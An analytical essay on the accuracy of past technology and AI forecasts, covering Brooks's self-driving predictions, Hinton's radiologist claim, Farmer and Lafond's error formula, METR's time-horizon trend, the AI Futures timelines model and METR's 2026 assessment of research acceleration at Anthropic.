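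Brooks's scoring is generous to him in one way. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes early, so it counts as correct however late the event is. He predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. The share was under 8.5% in 2025, so the prediction counts as a success, although he admits that it was far too optimistic. Both Brooks and Brundage were honest about their errors, but their self-assessments are hard to compare because Brundage's open-ended forecasts could err only by expecting too much progress, while Brooks's can err only by expecting too little.

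Some of his verdicts are also debatable. He gives language models as an example of something beyond deep learning, although he explains that they are deep neural networks. He marked long-term memory as missing, but by January 2026 ChatGPT could already draw on a user's earlier conversations, which is a partial form of it.

Only the taxi service clearly arrived earlier than Brooks predicted. He writes that Waymo has a service that "looks and feels like" the one he described, eight years ahead of his date. He doesn't count his prediction as a failure, because remote staff help the cars when the software is uncertain. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. So many cars requested human confirmation that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked intersections. This reliance on staff is a limitation, but a forecast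 about use should still count the rides, because passengers pay for them. Brooks himself puts Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year.

Industry leaders, by contrast, were too optimistic. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, some as early as 2018, and by his count none had come true. His strict definition of self-driving probably makes their record look worse, but many executives had promised cars that ordinary people could buy, and nobody sells a car that drives itself everywhere.

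### Radiologists

The neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made the decade's most quoted prediction about a job. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. He allowed that it might take ten, and both dates have now passed.

Hospitals wanted more radiologists in the meantime, and following Hinton's advice to stop training them would have made the shortage worse. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, employed over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that US training programs offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025.

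Hinton told the Times that he had spoken too broadly. He had meant only image analysis, and he thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. His original remark wrongly inferred the demand for radiologists from a program's accuracy on scans. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on other work, such as talking to doctors and patients and supervising scans. Software that read every image perfectly would still leave most of the job, and quicker readings can lead doctors to order more scans.

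### Errors about tests and errors about use

Metaculus users, participants in the 2022 tournament and most Go forecasters underestimated AI progress. Brundage overestimated it, although Agent57 reached one of the targets he had predicted too early, Montezuma's Revenge, in March 2020. Nearly all the large errors came from predicting dates that were too late. The 2014 forecast for Go was off by about eight years, and the researcher surveys' forecasts for the mathematics tasks were off by decades.

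Forecasts of when AI would be put to practical use mostly gave dates that were too early, and many of the errors are still growing. Each year without a self-driving car for sale adds a year to the executives' error. It is too soon to know whether these forecasts missed by more years than the forecasts of test results, but they erred more consistently in one direction. The exception is Waymo's taxi service, which arrived earlier than Brooks had predicted, though he had set out to correct other people's optimism.

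Brooks's explanation for the difference is that new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and changes to the whole economy move at different speeds, and people go wrong when they mistake the speed of one for that of another. A benchmark has a fixed set of questions, and a lab can use more compute to try to raise its score. A taxi service needs permits, staff, a fleet and a way to handle a power cut, which more compute can't supply. Hinton, in effect, used the speed of research to predict the speed of deployment.

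There is much less evidence about forecasts of AI use. None of the four kinds of question in the Metaculus tournament asked how many people or companies would use AI, so the best-scored crowd of the period has no record on the subject. The remaining forecasts come from a handful of individuals, several of whom were selling the product or became famous for being wrong. The bias towards early dates may be smaller among ordinary forecasters than among people whose predictions are remembered.

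## What past errors imply for forecasting now

Forecasts that extend a trend will be off by some amount, even with good data and sound reasoning, because growth rates vary. A forecaster needs to know how large these errors usually are, both to publish a realistic range and to recognize when a trend has broken.

### How large a miss is normal

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested price forecasts against historical records. They collected records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper, from transistors and DNA sequencing to milk and beer. For each technology, they started from a past year, estimated the rate of decline from the latest six years of prices available then, and forecast the price up to 20 years ahead. They compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual prices.

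Their model treats the logarithm of a price as a random walk with drift. Each year the log price moves by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and nothing in later years undoes the shock. The error of a forecast then grows as follows:

variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of yearly changes in the record, and K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, in natural logarithms. The term τ covers future shocks. The term τ²/m covers the error from estimating the drift from a short record, and it exceeds the first term when the horizon is longer than the record.

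Six years of prices contain five yearly changes, so for a forecast eight years ahead:

8 + 8²/5 = 20.8, and √20.8 ≈ 4.6
typical error = 4.6 × K

For transistors, Farmer and Lafond found K = 0.24. The typical error is therefore 1.1 in natural logarithms, or a factor of three, and about a third of forecasts should miss by more than that. Using 17 years of past data would reduce the factor only to 2.3, because more data doesn't remove the error from future shocks.

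Real errors were larger than this formula predicts. Shocks tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, their model matched the errors well, and the factor of three rose to about four. Their error estimates may still be too low for a forecaster who can't know which technologies will keep improving, because they excluded 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost rose.

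By this standard, the errors in the hardware forecasts of the 2010s were ordinary. AI Impacts' 2017 rate of improvement for graphics cards, extended over nine years, underestimated the gain in Nvidia's datacenter chips by a factor of about seven. A typical nine-year error is a factor of about five, assuming the transistor value of K and persistent shocks.

### Whether training compute broke its trend

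The extrapolation of OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time was 55,000 times too high after almost eight years, which is 10.9 in natural logarithms. Whether that lies inside the normal range depends on K, which nobody has measured for training compute. Farmer and Lafond found that K rises with the speed of improvement, and they fitted both a straight line and a curve to the relation. Training compute was growing 11.5-fold a year, far faster than anything in their data, so both fits have to stretch a long way. The table gives the typical error for four assumed values and then divides the actual miss by it:

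| Assumed K | Basis | Typical error after eight years | Miss ÷ typical error | The same, with persistent shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | Transistors | 3-fold | 10 | 7.7 |
| 0.83 | DNA sequencing, the most variable of the 53 | 44-fold | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.96 | Farmer and Lafond's curve | 80-fold | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 1.88 | Farmer and Lafond's straight line | 5,000-fold | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Normally distributed errors rarely exceed twice their typical size. The miss is therefore too large if training compute was as variable as any technology that Farmer and Lafond measured, and borderline if K is taken from their curve. It is unremarkable only with the value of K from the straight line, which would have given a 95% range for 2025 of about 10²⁴ to 10³⁹ FLOP. A forecaster who expected that much variability should not have extrapolated a trend.

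A break in the trend is the better explanation, and it fits Epoch AI's suggestion that catch-up growth ended around 2018. The comparison is also loose, because Farmer and Lafond studied prices, while training compute depends on how much companies choose to spend. A forecaster in 2018 could still have learned from the formula that, even with K at 0.83, the plausible range for 2025 covered almost seven orders of magnitude.

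### What studies of old forecasts found

In a 2012 retrospective study for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, found that a forecast's method and time horizon mattered more to its accuracy than most other features (as described in New Space Economy, 2026). She found that methods based on quantitative trends predicted timing better than expert opinion did. She also warned against forecasts with no date, no measure and no testable event.

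*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Mullins is an author of both this study and the previous one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

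Accuracy also depends on the field. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reported that a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communication. The steady fall in the price of computing probably helped, because it gave Kahn and Wiener a trend to rely on.

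The AI forecasts only partly fit these findings. Brundage did much better when he extrapolated from a curve of Atari scores than when he relied on judgment, but the worst numerical miss of the decade also came from a quantitative trend. Trend methods are more accurate on average, but they can miss badly when the record is short and the horizon is long.

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

The most widely used trend in current AI forecasting comes from METR. METR gives AI systems software tasks, times skilled people on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates a system's success rate to the time people needed. A system's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR also reports time horizons for 80% success.

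METR originally found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of its later data, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or more than tenfold growth a year. The choice of rate has a large effect. Suppose that a system can do tasks that take a person one working day, and a forecaster wants to know when it will manage tasks that take a working year, about 250 times as long:

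- 250-fold growth ≈ 8 doublings
- at 7 months each: about 4.6 years
- at 3.5 months each: about 2.3 years

Tasks can always be made longer, so task length need not hit a ceiling as Finnveden's language tests did. It also relates more directly to work than a percentage score on a test does.

But the trend rests on one benchmark, as efficiency forecasts once rested on AlexNet. The benchmark covers only coding, which AI companies have made a priority, so it probably overstates progress in other fields. The trend also sped up only recently, and *METR Time Horizons* includes a scenario in which it returns to a seven-month doubling time by the end of 2026. The faster rate's resemblance to OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time is a coincidence, but both describe a few years in which developers were scaling up something new.

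Daniel Kokotajlo, who helps run the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers METR's time-horizon trend the best single source of evidence available but is nervous about relying on it. He points out in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that the people METR timed on longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those it timed on shorter ones. METR's curve-fitting can also assign a system a shorter time horizon after it improves at some tasks. Each new set of tasks takes people longer to do, so it costs more to build. Kokotajlo worries that METR will have largely stopped measuring by 2027, just when forecasters will most want to know whether growth is steady or speeding up.

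### The AI Futures model

In December 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues published a model that starts from METR's trend and changes its speed over time. Its first milestone is an automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The model estimates how much effective compute such an AI needs by extending METR's time horizons to a length the modelers guess would be sufficient. It then simulates how quickly a company would reach that amount.

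Two features of the model correct errors in older models. Growth in computing and staff slows as companies run into limits on chips, investment, hiring and energy, instead of continuing at a fixed rate. AI also speeds up the research that improves AI, a feedback loop that Cotra's 2020 model left out and Davidson's included. The modelers run many simulations with different settings, which gives a range of dates instead of one.

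With Lifland's settings, the model's median date for the automated coder is late 2030. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032 because the model might contain mistakes and training data could become scarce. Kokotajlo's settings give 2029, and his own forecast is 2030. Lifland's range is wide, with a 10% chance that the automated coder arrives by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it takes until 2085 or later.

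The group had already published a model with feedback in April 2025, alongside its scenario *AI 2027*. On the median settings, that model put a slightly more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder, in January 2027. The new one puts it in December 2031. Very little of the five-year delay came from new data:

| What changed | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI that automates only part of research | 2 years |
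| Slower growth in computing and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments limited by computing as well as by people | 1 year |
| New estimates of other settings, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |

The old model assumed that research never gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and it also contained a programming error. So adding a missing factor to a forecast can introduce an error as large as the one caused by leaving it out. In April, Lifland put his own median at 2030 rather than the model's 2028 to allow for unknown mistakes, and he thinks that was right.

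The new model's results still depend heavily on the shape of one trend. Kokotajlo's 2029 date assumes that time horizons grow faster than exponentially. The argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential. With exponential growth and his other settings unchanged, the date moves to 2034. If time horizons grow exponentially but double every four months, as they did for recent models, the date is 2030.

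The time horizon an automated coder would need is even less certain. Kokotajlo asks whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough, or whether it would have to be a hundred years. If horizons double every seven months, they would take about six years to grow from one month to a hundred years.

Kokotajlo was more careful about extrapolating the recent speed-up than the people who extended OpenAI's line had been. He noted that progress had also accelerated on other benchmarks since 2024, when companies began to expand reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. That expansion must slow once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training compute, so he expected progress to return towards its long-run rate. The same catch-up argument would have helped forecasters in 2018. The modelers also follow a rule of thumb that a trend is likely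 to last about as long as it already has. Farmer and Lafond's formula partly supports this rule, because when τ equals m, uncertainty about the drift adds no more to the variance than future shocks do.

The modelers defend building a model because it makes assumptions visible, and they believe trend extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone. Mullins's study supports them on timing. The modelers also say many of the model's settings are intuitive guesses and nobody should trust it completely. Critics in late 2026 mostly thought the model's dates were too late, because of what METR had found at Anthropic.

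### METR's estimate for Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed employees and studied internal data on computing, staff, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

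Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of model abilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

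This is direct evidence on the feedback that older forecasts had ignored or assumed. Its weakness is the short record, because the faster period had lasted only a year. The scores that Epoch AI publishes for released models show how much the result can depend on where the period ends. Anthropic's best public model gained 12.9 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Compare two end points for the months that followed:

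| Last model counted | Released | Points a year since Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 16.4 | 1.3 times |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 22.4 | 1.7 times |

Adding twelve days of data and one model turns a modest speed-up into a large one, much as adding AlphaGo Zero steepened OpenAI's trend line. The scores are also uncertain by about three points either way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), accepts that the public models' scores alone could reflect a single jump with no lasting change of pace. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because their scores continue the faster trend.

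He also found it odd that the result surprised so many people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks METR's result is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whose dates the AI Futures group had just moved back.

### From a doubling to a forecast

Cotra (2026) drew the boldest conclusion, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her 2020 model treated efficiency gains as a fixed trend, whereas she now infers from a faster trend how much research produced it.

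If only efficiency speeds up, it has to do so by more than a factor of two for the growth of effective compute to double. Suppose that training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 10-fold, which are 0.7 and 1.0 orders of magnitude:

- total before: 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.7 orders of magnitude a year
- doubled total: 3.4
- needed from efficiency: 3.4 − 0.7 = 2.7, or 2.7 times the old rate

Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. She assumes that researchers' labour and the computing they use for experiments matter equally, so if the supply of computing doesn't change, their work has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or 4- to 9-fold. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, so she settles on roughly 10-fold. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12-fold.

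This result depends heavily on the equal weighting. For efficiency to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour must speed up 6-fold if the weights are equal, 3.7-fold if labour counts for 70% of research output, and 21-fold if it counts for only 30%. Cotra stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

She then asks what happens if faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. The naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. METR's data support the first step, but the extrapolation also requires the feedback to keep strengthening, which one year of observations can't establish. The AI Futures group tested the same question in its own model, looking only at improvements in AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. On its median settings, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the one before, although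 doublings got faster in 38% of its simulations.

The evidence that might settle the matter is not public. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it could help competitors. METR disclosed the redactions and wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary critical of Anthropic, describes a case where the difference between the public and private versions mattered. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

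Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for giving METR access at all, and suggests that Congress obtain the full report. Other forecasters can't rerun the estimate the way Sevilla and colleagues reran OpenAI's in 2022.

### Tests and measured work

METR's result concerns well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to wider abilities uncertain. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) soon dropped that qualification, reporting simply that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

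Kokotajlo would prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up real programming, but nobody has measured it regularly. Attempts so far have had opposite biases. In surveys, people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, as an earlier METR trial found. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on such a survey, citing its small sample and the framing of its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected to a similar claim about a newer model and proposed that an outside party interview staff who understand the work in detail.

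Randomized trials can instead underestimate how much AI helps. In its trials, METR randomly decides whether a developer may use AI on each task. METR (2026) reported in February that some developers had stopped submitting the tasks where AI would help most, because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer how much researchers had sped up from the growth in Anthropic's code output, which is easy to count. Colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. One reader objected that developers may test more ideas without finding good ones more often.

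Revenue avoids most of these problems, because customers pay for work they find useful. The AI Futures group notes that the leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year in late 2025, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, their revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gives this method some weight but notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

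Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue growth has since risen to an annualized 8-fold in early 2026. Starting from the same $20 billion, 8-fold growth would reach $100 trillion almost two years earlier. But part of the rise comes from combining two companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, so the combined rate climbs towards 10 as Anthropic's share grows, even if neither company speeds up. Rather than extending the combined trend, it would be better to forecast each company separately and then consider how long a company that is already large can keep growing tenfold a year.
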